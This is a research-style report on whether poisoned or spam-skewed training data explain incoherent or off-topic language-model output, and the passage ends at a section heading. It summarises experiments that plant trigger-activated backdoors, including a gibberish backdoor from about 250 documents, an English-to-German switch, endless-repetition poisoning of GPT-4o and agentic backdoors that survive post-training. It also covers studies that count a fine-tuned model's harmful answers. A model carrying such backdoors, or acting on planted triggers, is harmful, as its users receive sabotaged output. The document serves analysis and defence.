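# Do incoherent and off-topic AI outputs come from poisoned or skewed training data?

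## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model, such as those behind the assistants ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of the output is fluent, but occasionally a model writes gibberish, drifts to a subject nobody raised, or keeps using the same odd word in its answers. One explanation is that the model learned this behavior from bad training material, which somebody planted or which got in by accident. Some people call this "alignment poisoning", a phrase with no settled meaning.

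In its strongest form, the explanation is that a model generates text solely from the probabilities it learned in training. If training repeatedly pairs a context with a continuation no user would want there, such as random characters, a gambling advert or an overused word, the model will give that continuation a high probability whenever the same or a similar context appears. On this view, the model works as designed and the fault lies in its training data.

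The claim that training causes strange outputs is trivially true in one sense, because a model generates every output, good or bad, from probabilities learned in training. The version worth testing specifies particular documents, or a particular reward, and predicts that a model trained without them would not produce the strange output.

### How a model comes to write text

Before training, developers fix the model's vocabulary, a list of the units of text, called tokens, that it reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a short phrase, and a vocabulary usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A separate program compiles the list from a sample of text, largely by frequency. A string common in that sample therefore gets its own entry, even if it rarely appears in the text later used to train the model.

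In the next stage, pretraining, the model is given a very large body of text, mostly from the public web. At each position in the text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Nobody labels the text as good or bad during this process. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens, a small amount of text by commercial standards but far more than any team could read.

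A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference optimisation, which makes the answers people prefer more probable. Many developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. The model writes attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

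When a user types a question, the finished model turns the conversation so far into a probability for each possible next token. A piece of software called the sampler picks one, appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The sampler can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), but more often it draws at random, with a setting called temperature, $\theta$, that sharpens or flattens the odds:

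$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\theta}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\theta}}$$

Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and the only other token has 0.1. At $\theta = 0.5$, the first token's probability rises to about 0.99. At $\theta = 2$, it falls to 0.75, so the unlikely token appears in a quarter of draws even though nothing the model learned has changed. A strange token is therefore weak evidence about training until one knows the sampler settings.

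### Associations, and how repetition changes them

Here, an association means the conditional probability of a continuation given a certain context. The easiest way to see how training data shape it is to count. Suppose the phrase "add two cups of" occurs 100 times in a collection of web pages. The collection then gains 100 copies of a spam page in which "casino" follows the phrase.

| Next word | Count before | Probability before | Count after | Probability after |
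|---|---|---|---|---|
| flour | 60 | 60% | 60 | 30% |
| sugar | 30 | 30% | 30 | 15% |
| milk | 10 | 10% | 10 | 5% |
| casino | 0 | 0% | 100 | 50% |

The probability of "flour" has halved, even though no recipe was removed. The 50% for "casino" accurately describes the collection but is useless to a cook. This report calls this a "skewed association", meaning an association that matches the training data or reward but not what a user would want. A hundred pages are a negligible share of the web, but they matter here because the phrase is rare. If a phrase occurred nowhere else, a handful of pages would supply all of its continuations. This is why a rare phrase can work as a trigger, which is an input chosen to set off a planted behaviour. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that is absent when the trigger is absent.

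Unlike a count table, a neural network shares parameters across contexts, so an association learned in one context affects similar ones. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on harmful advice in which every prompt included an instruction to reply between a start tag and an end tag. One of the models gave coherent but harmful answers to ordinary questions 21.8% of the time with the instruction and less than 0.2% of the time without it. With a reworded instruction, for which a count table would have no row, the rate was 11.2%. The test used eight questions with fifty answers to each, so the decimals are unreliable, but the gap is large.

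Models can also learn regularities in the training data that nobody intended. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the bad behaviour permanently. But the safe answers happened to be much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could bring the behaviour back.

### Four kinds of bad answer

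People use "the model went wrong" for several different things. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. These are invented replies:

- Incoherent: "Egg the the lantern of of seventy boil ;; seventy seventy seventy"
- Off-topic: "Wooden tennis rackets gave way to metal ones, and then to carbon fibre."
- False: "For a soft yolk, boil it for forty-five minutes."
- Harmful: "Microwave it whole at full power, and keep your face close to the door so you can see when it's done."

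Only the egg-and-lantern reply is incoherent. The tennis reply is coherent but off-topic, and the other two answer the user's question. The kinds can overlap, since false advice is often harmful, and a stray odd word in an otherwise sensible answer is hard to classify as either incoherent or off-topic. The distinctions still matter because the claim is about incoherent and off-topic output, while much of the research on bad training data measures harmful answers. An experiment in which poisoned data lead a model to give fluent, dangerous advice shows that data can skew a model, but not that skewed data produce gibberish.

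### Two ways to put a number on incoherence

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, which need not be the one that wrote it. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the scoring model gives to token number $t$ after reading everything before it. The perplexity of a text of $N$ tokens is the geometric mean of the inverted probabilities, and its logarithm is an ordinary average:

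$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1}\times\frac{1}{p_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}, \qquad \log \mathrm{PPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{p_t}$$

If the scoring model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely options at each step. Random tokens score very high, so the measure suits experiments that try to make a model write gibberish. Souly and colleagues treat a rise of more than 50 as noticeable degradation. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) counts any output above 100 as gibberish.

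Perplexity is unreliable for repetitive text, because a loop is easy to predict and so scores as if it were excellent prose. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, repeated the last token of sentences from good Wikipedia articles twelve times, and the average perplexity fell from 412 to 35. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text that keeps repeating "carrots are carrot" scores 4.29, while the grammatical "What is the sound of the carrot?" scores 50.31. These are constructed cases or single examples, but *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) also reports surprisingly low values for loops that models produced on their own.

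Perplexity can miss changes of subject. In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a perplexity of 15.14 for real web text, but only 11.51 for texts stitched together from unrelated passages, one of which jumped from Android programming to American football. They had picked those passages because they were easy to predict, however, and texts stitched from random sources scored 22.16. A jump in topic therefore seems to raise perplexity somewhat, but by less than choosing predictable passages can lower it.

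A perplexity cut-off can also flag coherent text as incoherent. Wang and colleagues found that deleting the final punctuation mark raised average perplexity from 169 to 280, and that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones. A cut-off of 50 or 100 is safe only when an experiment compares similar texts under the same scoring model, as Souly and colleagues do by comparing outputs with and without the trigger.

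Perplexity as written above also leaves out the user's question. One fix is to compute the probability of the answer given the prompt. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) calls the average log-probability computed this way "coherence". An off-topic answer should then score worse, but a loop should still score well because the arithmetic is the same.

Low perplexity also does not mean that an answer is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simple copying task in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. If a model of a common type copies some endless sequence of bits with complete confidence, there are other sequences that it copies wrongly, even though the perplexity of the correct copy approaches its minimum as those sequences get longer. Perplexity averages over the whole sequence, so one wrong bit at the end of a long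 run of correct ones barely changes it.

The other usual measure is a coherence score from 0 to 100. Researchers give the question and answer to a second language model, the judge, and ask it for a score. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) prints the prompt, which many studies share almost word for word. Zero means the answer makes "absolutely no sense", 50 means rambling, and 100 means the model that answered clearly understood the question. Researchers often average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, instead of taking the single most likely one.

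Because the judge is given the question, it can penalise an off-topic reply. But the prompt gives no reference score for good English about the wrong subject, so the tennis answer could get almost any score, and a middling score could mean either garbled text or an off-topic answer. The prompt also slightly contradicts itself. It requires "no hallucinations" for a score of 100, yet a later line says a completely incorrect answer can still get 100. In the version printed in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), that line adds the example of something a mean person might say. The line is evidently meant to keep falsehood and malice from counting as incoherence.

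Studies of misalignment mostly use the coherence score as a filter. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment with human values and above 50 for coherence, so incoherent answers are left out of the count. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences and collected 1,200 replies. The judge classed 918 as coherent, and 54 of those as misaligned. The other 282 replies, more than five times the number of misaligned ones, are the relevant ones for studying incoherent and off-topic output, but a reader who saw only the misalignment rate would not know they existed. Nobody can attribute them to the training data without a matching count for the model before fine-tuning. The misalignment rate also varied with the scoring method, from 3.7% to 12.9%, when the same researchers re-scored identical answers with different judges and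 slightly different cut-off rules.

### Who skewed the association, and when

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines poisoning as deliberately injecting crafted samples into training data to manipulate a model. The attacker is usually an outsider, and an attack can happen at any stage of training. An attacker can, for example, edit a web page that will end up in a pretraining collection, add wrong treatment guidelines to a medical fine-tuning set, or submit dishonest preference ratings.

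Contamination is unwanted material that arrives with no intent to change the model. The people behind it are spammers chasing search rankings, or anyone who publishes machine-written text, and it enters mostly through the web text behind the vocabulary and pretraining. (Researchers also say "contamination" when test questions leak into training data, which is a different problem.)

The developer is responsible for a skewed reward, which arises during post-training. The grading program or the human raters give high scores to outputs that differ slightly from what users want, and training amplifies the difference. This can happen even if no document in the training set is bad.

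A security framework covers only part of this. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, according to the OECD's summary. A spammer who has never thought about language models has no goal of attacking one. But the writer's intent doesn't change how a text affects training, so the hundred casino pages would shift the probabilities just as far if a saboteur had written them. Intent matters for defence and blame, but it cannot be inferred from the output.

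Two rival explanations don't involve a skewed association. The input may be too unlike the training data for the model to handle well, a mismatch called distribution shift. Or the model's probabilities may be sound, and the fault may arise during generation, from the sampler's settings, a loop in which the model's output feeds back into its input, or a software bug.

These causes can act together on one output. *DharmaOCR* (2026), reviewing work on repetition loops, finds more than one cause, since each repeat of a token makes the next more probable and repetitive training data also contribute. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one poisoned fine-tuning example was enough to make OpenAI's GPT-4o repeat itself up to a limit of 16,000 tokens, where a normal output had been about 500. The poisoned example presumably started those loops, and the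 rising probability of each repeat may well have kept them going. Neither can be singled out as the real cause, but a developer can still retrain without the example and see whether the loops stop.

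## Planted data that makes a model write gibberish

The best evidence that training data can make a model incoherent comes from researchers who plant the bad data themselves. They know which documents they added, and they can train the same model without them for comparison. An outsider who sees a strange answer from a commercial assistant doesn't know which bad documents, if any, it was trained on, and can't retrain it without them.

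### Gibberish that outlasts post-training

In October 2024, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reported what seems to be the first experiment of this kind on pretraining data. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In the poisoned runs, 0.1% of the tokens, or about 100 million, were planted. The planted documents imitated chats in which the user's message contained a trigger and the assistant replied with random characters.

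The researchers then post-trained each model on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with preference optimisation. They gave it ordinary instructions with the trigger added and used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to measure the perplexity of its answers, counting any answer above 100 as gibberish. By that measure, up to 100% of a poisoned model's answers were gibberish. Without the trigger, its answers had a perplexity indistinguishable from an unpoisoned model's.

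Poisoning 0.01% of the training tokens worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or one planted token in 100,000.

The same researchers planted other behaviours in separate models. In one set of documents, the assistant repeated the user's prompt instead of responding to it. This off-topic behaviour also survived post-training.

Another set of planted chats produced nonsense by accident. The chats showed an assistant complying with harmful requests in fluent English, but the finished models gave no more harmful answers than unpoisoned ones. When the trigger was present, they often wrote incoherent text instead, and one answer kept repeating a garbled headline. The original version of *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* suggested that safety training had overwritten the backdoor. The later conference version withdrew that explanation because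 the models could not reliably produce the planted behaviour even before safety training. They had seen only about 5% of the text in a full training run and may have been too weak to learn the behaviour. Coherent planted text can therefore lead to incoherent output, but if weakness was the reason, the effect should fade in better-trained models.

### A fixed number of documents

If poisoning a large model takes 0.1% of its training data, an attacker needs an enormous amount of text. A year later, Souly and colleagues tested whether the share matters. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination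 three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it worked at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, above the researchers' cut-off of 50.

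The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up a tiny part of the largest model's data:

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Gibberish after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | Yes |
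| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Yes |

The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, though it would have needed about twenty times as many if the outcome depended on their share of the training data. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training for every model size, after the model had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

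The 2024 experiment roughly fits the threshold that Souly and colleagues found, which lies between 168,000 and 420,000 planted tokens. The lowest rate that was clearly effective in 2024 works out to a million planted tokens, and the next rate down, 100,000 tokens, was not clearly effective. The comparison is loose because the planted documents differed and the 2024 researchers measured gibberish only after post-training.

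### Why the count matters more than the share

If a phrase occurs only in planted text, the planted text supplies every continuation of it, as the "add two cups of" example implies. In a table that counts the continuations of each phrase, another trillion tokens of clean text would change only the rows for other phrases.

Training works by reducing a total called the loss, which adds up how improbable the model found each token that actually came next. If $q$ is the probability the model gave to a token, the total splits into two sums:

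$$L = \sum_{\text{clean text}} \log\frac{1}{q} \;+\; \sum_{\text{text after the trigger}} \log\frac{1}{q}$$

Clean text contributes nothing to the right-hand sum. To reduce that part of the loss, the model has to predict the text that follows the trigger, and only the poisoned documents contain examples of that text.

A count table would learn the association from a single document, but a neural network needs repeated exposure because it changes its parameters a little at a time. Evidently, 100 documents were too few. Souly and colleagues found some support for this when they packed many poisoned samples into the same training step. The model then needed more poisoned samples in total, possibly because it needs a certain number of separate updates.

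The argument isn't conclusive, because a network shares parameters across contexts, and training on clean text can weaken what the model learned from poison. A larger model sees more clean text between poisoned documents but also learns more from each example, and the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed may partly reflect these two effects cancelling out. Still, clean data seems to dilute the poison very little. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Their fitted curve implies that a hundredfold increase in clean data requires only a handful more poisoned examples, though they caution that other curves could fit similar data.

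Later work supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but it does not support 250 as a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden use of a software tool in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Model size can also matter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes poisoning small add-on modules instead of whole models. A 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, although the larger model had only one to four runs per setting.

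### Why random training text produces random output

Each planted reply in the 2024 experiment was a different random string, so memorising one would not help the model predict another. The model could learn only that anything can follow the trigger.

Suppose the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and each is equally likely to come next. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $q_i$, its average loss per token is

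$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\log\frac{1}{q_i} \;\ge\; \log V,$$

and the two sides are equal only when every $q_i$ is $1/V$. Take a vocabulary of four tokens. A model that gives each of them 25% has an average loss of 1.39. A model that gives one token 70% and the others 10% each does better whenever the favoured token comes up, but that happens only a quarter of the time, and its average loss is 1.82. Training therefore pushes the model towards spreading probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary.

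The sampler then draws from that spread and produces gibberish. If the spread were even, lowering the temperature would not help, because raising equal probabilities to the same power leaves them equal. An even spread over 200,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 200,000. The perplexity increases that Souly and colleagues report are far smaller, so their models presumably learned only a rough approximation of an even spread.

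Random text may be unusually easy to plant because the model only has to learn when to produce it. For a backdoor that produces a coherent harmful answer or a correctly formed command, the model must also learn what to write, which may be why the planted harmful answers failed in 2024 and why *SilentCall* needed so many examples.

### Switching language, and what clean training does

Souly and colleagues also tested a more specific change than random output. They planted a switch from English to German in a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open family of research models. They resumed the model's pretraining from the halfway point and varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. In a separate test, they poisoned the model about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and near the end.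 When they held the size of the updates constant, the timing made no difference.

German text after an English prompt is coherent and may even be a sensible continuation, so the evidence that planted data can make a model's output incoherent comes from the random-token experiments.

The researchers then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. In one run, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took longer than the last. The backdoor weakened at different speeds depending on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but with only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about why.

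Training on clean data also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to strings that resembled the trigger. These mistaken switches soon became rare, while much of the response to the real trigger remained.

### Answers that never end

Endless repetition is also incoherent, and poisoned fine-tuning data can cause it, but the GPT-4o result in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* is weaker evidence than it may sound. The fine-tuning set contained only ten examples, so the one poisoned example was a tenth of the data. The model ran to its output limit when users asked it to repeat something a certain number of times. It repeated the right word but didn't stop at the requested number. Its answers to ordinary questions stayed as short as before, and GPT-4, acting as judge, still rated them 9.3 or 9.4 out of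 10.

A model normally stops by producing a special token that marks the end of an answer. Training can skew the probability of that token, as it can any other association. Before any poisoning, the researchers asked seven models for very long outputs, such as a count to 16,000. The average lengths stayed below 2,000 tokens, apparently because the example answers used in post-training had been short. After training on one very long example, GPT-4o exceeded that length, but only when asked to repeat something.

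A test with a trigger is more relevant to unexplained nonsense, because the user hasn't asked for anything repetitive. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that was 1% poisoned, and tested three kinds of poison. Answers to ordinary questions averaged 110 to 125 tokens. Adding a short trigger phrase raised the average to about 4,500 tokens for two kinds of poison and somewhat less for the third. When the researchers also changed the training procedure to make the end token less probable, every answer ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens. An outsider who plants documents could not make that change, so the 4,500 figure is a fairer measure of what poisoned data can do alone.

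### Whether post-training removes planted behaviour

Most people use a model only after post-training, which could in principle erase a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through realistic post-training. They instead ran a smaller test on their language-switching models, fine-tuning them on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. But they chose examples that trained the models against the planted behavior, which a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't do.

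Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed planted data through more stages of training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour was a harmful action by an agent, a model that can run commands on a computer. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text, the largest model took the action on 92.7% of test prompts and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest model took the action on 10.5%. Models trained without poison never took it, even when the trigger was present.

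Those percentages overstate the risk for a single answer, because the researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt if any attempt succeeded. If every prompt were equally susceptible, 92.7% would correspond to about an 8% chance per attempt, and 10.5% to about 0.35%. The gibberish backdoor of 2024 was far more reliable. The newer experiment shows that reinforcement learning, which the 2024 researchers did not use, does not always remove a planted behaviour either. The best result was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end.

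Other recent results are less favourable to the attacker. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference optimisation disabled a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning, and the model then gave similar answers with and without the trigger. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean supervised fine-tuning cut the success rate of an agent's backdoor from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 44% and 55%.

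Clean training may remove a planted behaviour best when the clean examples contradict that behaviour, which would fit most of these results. English answers to German questions contradict a switch to German, and the preference data in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* trained the model to give harmless answers, contradicting a backdoor that undermined its refusals. Ordinary post-training data contain no examples of a random string followed by random characters, which may be why the gibberish survived so well. This is a guess, because the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

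### From planted gibberish to everyday nonsense

Planted data can clearly make a model incoherent, but it is much harder to show that planted data explains the nonsense people actually see. This is mainly because the poisoned models in these experiments behaved normally without their trigger, and a user who has never heard of the trigger is unlikely to type it. Without the trigger, the language-switching version of Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on seven standard tests.

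The trigger could still reach the model in other ways. The 2024 researchers suggested that a publisher might put one in its web pages to stop models from using the text. A user could then set it off by asking about the page. The ordinary-looking trigger that Hu and colleagues used can appear in a user's own request. A backdoor can also leak into ordinary conversations if the training data contains too much poison. Of the 36 backdoored models in *SilentCall* trained on at least as much clean data as poison, 31 misfired on no more than 2% of untriggered prompts, but the behaviour did not stay hidden when poison outnumbered clean data. Such leaks are unlikely in pretraining, where clean tokens would outnumber planted ones by hundreds of thousands to one.

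A reliable backdoor should also produce nonsense repeatedly from the same prompt, and deleting the trigger should stop it. A garbled answer that disappears when the user resends the prompt doesn't fit this pattern, although a weak backdoor that works on a few percent of attempts could look much the same.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and that producing gibberish is a simple goal for an attack. Anthropic, which took part in Souly's study, likewise limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". But larger models aren't necessarily safer, because in several of the experiments they were easier to poison. A better reason to doubt that the attack would work on commercial models is that developers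 often remove low-quality text before pretraining, and documents full of random characters are among the easiest to spot. The 2024 researchers thought that a filter based on perplexity might catch their gibberish documents, while fluent poison would probably get through.

News coverage seems to include demonstrations of data poisoning but no confirmed case of planted data making a deployed model write gibberish. Typical of this coverage, Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, from July 2026, describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, used ten poisoned examples to make a freely downloadable model write insecure code. She planted the data herself, and the model wrote working code, not gibberish. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists, because a backdoor that is never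 triggered produces nothing to report, and a developer who found one might not disclose it.

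## Spam and model-written text that nobody planted as an attack

A few hundred planted documents can make a model produce gibberish. Spammers publish far more pages than that, repeating the same phrases to climb search rankings, and developers collect those pages along with the rest of the web. If intent makes no difference to training, spam should be able to skew a model's associations as well as deliberate poisoning does. The best-documented case is the Chinese part of the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in May 2024.

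### How a spam phrase becomes one token

Within days of the release, Tianle Cai, a Princeton doctoral student, found that most of the longest Chinese tokens came from spam and pornography sites, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 729*. MIT Technology Review, quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024), counted more than 90 such phrases among the 100 longest tokens.

Spam phrases got into GPT-4o's vocabulary through byte-pair encoding, the usual procedure for building a vocabulary. It starts with single bytes, counts every pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. One of GPT-4o's tokens is 天天中彩票, roughly "win the lottery every day". The procedure might first join 彩 and 票 into the word for "lottery", then 天 and 天 into "every day", and finally join the pieces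 into a single token because so many gambling pages repeat the slogan. An English slogan would rarely become a single token, because the procedure usually splits text at spaces before it starts merging, and written Chinese has no spaces between words.

In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) labelled the Chinese tokens by hand. They called a token polluted if it pointed to pornography, gambling, unofficial game servers or online video, or was an odd fragment such as "leave something for the master".

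The paper's figures for the share of polluted tokens don't agree. According to the abstract, more than 23% of tokens with more than two Chinese characters relate to pornography or gambling. In the main results, 46.6% of such tokens are polluted in some way, and pornography and gambling alone account for 40.9%. The 23% seems to come from a larger set, the 3,920 tokens with two or more characters, of which 912 (23.3%) are polluted in some way. Two-character tokens are mostly ordinary words, so including them halves the share. The 46.6% is also uncertain, because it implies about 1,660 tokens with three or more characters, while a screenshot of the labelling tool lists only 923.

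None of these figures measures a share of the training text. The Language Log post treats a count of 90 of the 100 longest tokens as if it meant 90% of the language used to train the model. One reader, Dominik Lukes, objected that the sample used to build a vocabulary isn't the text used to train the model. Another pointed out that spammers repeat long phrases, so a list of the longest tokens makes spam look more common than it is.

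### Explaining and repeating polluted tokens

Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's models two simple tasks. In one, the model had to explain a token, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the explanation was right. In the other, the OpenAI model had to repeat the token exactly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Explain, ordinary tokens | Explain, polluted tokens | Repeat, ordinary tokens | Repeat, polluted tokens |
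|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4-turbo has an older vocabulary with no polluted tokens, so it splits the same phrases into shorter, more common tokens. It still did 13.9 percentage points worse at explaining them, probably because many are slang or code words, such as "green grass", the name of a pornographic app. Some of GPT-4o's 44.3-point drop is therefore unrelated to how the phrases are divided into tokens.

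The repetition results are harder to dismiss, because copying a phrase doesn't require knowing what it means. GPT-4-turbo copied every phrase, while GPT-4o failed on nearly half. But the two models differ in both training data and vocabulary, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the failures. OpenAI's gpt-oss models would allow a cleaner test, since they use the polluted vocabulary and anyone can download them. A researcher could give one of them a gambling phrase as a single token, and then as separate characters. The training data would be the same both times, so if the model failed only on the single token, the cause would be the token rather than what the model had learned about gambling.

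The scores also don't separate incoherent or off-topic outputs from other failures. A fluent but mistaken explanation scores the same as gibberish, and a copy with one wrong character scores the same as an unrelated phrase. Zhang and colleagues print examples in which the models give nonsensical explanations and repeat irrelevant text, but nobody has counted how many of the failures were incoherent or off-topic.

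### Why one spam phrase might lead to another

Zhang and colleagues found that a polluted token in the question often led to other polluted tokens in the answer. They suggest that spam phrases appear next to each other on web pages, so the model learns to link them during pretraining. Post-training data contain almost no gambling slogans, so post-training doesn't weaken the link. As in the "casino" example, nearly all the training text that follows a slogan would then come from spam pages.

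The researchers call this an assumption and support it with one page from mC4, a public collection of web text in many languages. Most of the page is ordinary Chinese news from 2019, but spam fills the top and bottom, and one gambling phrase appears 67 times. The page shows that spam phrases occur together, and that a filter that classified pages by their main text might let them through. It doesn't show that GPT-4o learned anything from pages like it. The researchers built vocabularies from mixtures of clean and polluted text, but unlike in the poisoning experiments, they didn't train a language model with and without the spam.

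A rival explanation fits the repetition scores equally well. OpenAI may have built the vocabulary from an unfiltered sample and then removed most of the spam before pretraining, leaving the model with tokens that hardly ever appeared in its training data. Such under-trained tokens cause trouble because the model has learned too little about them, not because it has learned the wrong thing.

Some evidence from another model supports the idea that post-training leaves such associations in place. The last layer of a language model holds a row of numbers for each token, and these rows determine which tokens become more probable together. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) analysed that layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Chinese model, and found groups of tokens too offensive to print, both before and after post-training. But this single-author study examined the model's parameters,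 not its answers, and a group of linked tokens does no harm unless something in the conversation makes the model favour it.

### How much spam the web contains

Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate the contents of the training data from the vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding adds common strings first, so a token's position in the list roughly indicates its frequency. From the position of one token, the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress, they estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into a public collection at that rate and built a new vocabulary, the name was at position 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in OpenAI's list. This is decent evidence about the sample used to build the vocabulary, but OpenAI hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't check whether the model was trained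 on the same mixture.

They add that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite word for "hello". That figure seems to compare the amount of text, not the number of appearances. The two tokens are close together in the list, so their estimated frequencies should be nearly equal. But the name has five characters and the greeting has two, which accounts for a factor of 2.5.

A year later, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), including three of the same researchers, examined the web text directly in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*. They sampled eleven public collections of Chinese text and Common Crawl, the web archive that many training sets are drawn from. They built a vocabulary from each sample and used a fine-tuned model to sort the tokens into categories. In the February 2021 crawl, 35% of the Chinese tokens they counted were polluted. The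 share rose to 63% in 2023, fell to 35% in 2024, and reached 80% in 2026.

The researchers summarise the 2026 result as 68.72% of the snapshot being adult content, which overstates it. They counted only tokens of at least three Chinese characters, and spam phrases are unusually likely to become long tokens. By this measure, 25.4% of mC4's Chinese tokens are polluted, whereas the 2025 study checked the polluted tokens in mC4 by hand and put them at 2.14% of all its Chinese text. The methods differ in other ways, but most of that gap probably comes from leaving out the short tokens. The definition of pollution is also broad enough to include *Honor of Kings*, a mainstream video game, and the phrase "watch online".

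Filtering evidently helps, since five collections that draw on trusted sources or filter for quality had less than 1% pollution, while OSCAR, which is close to raw web text, had 83%. A list of banned phrases would not be enough, because 96% of the polluted tokens appeared in only one of the eleven collections and gambling sites keep changing their names.

### Gambling text in OpenAI's models of 2026

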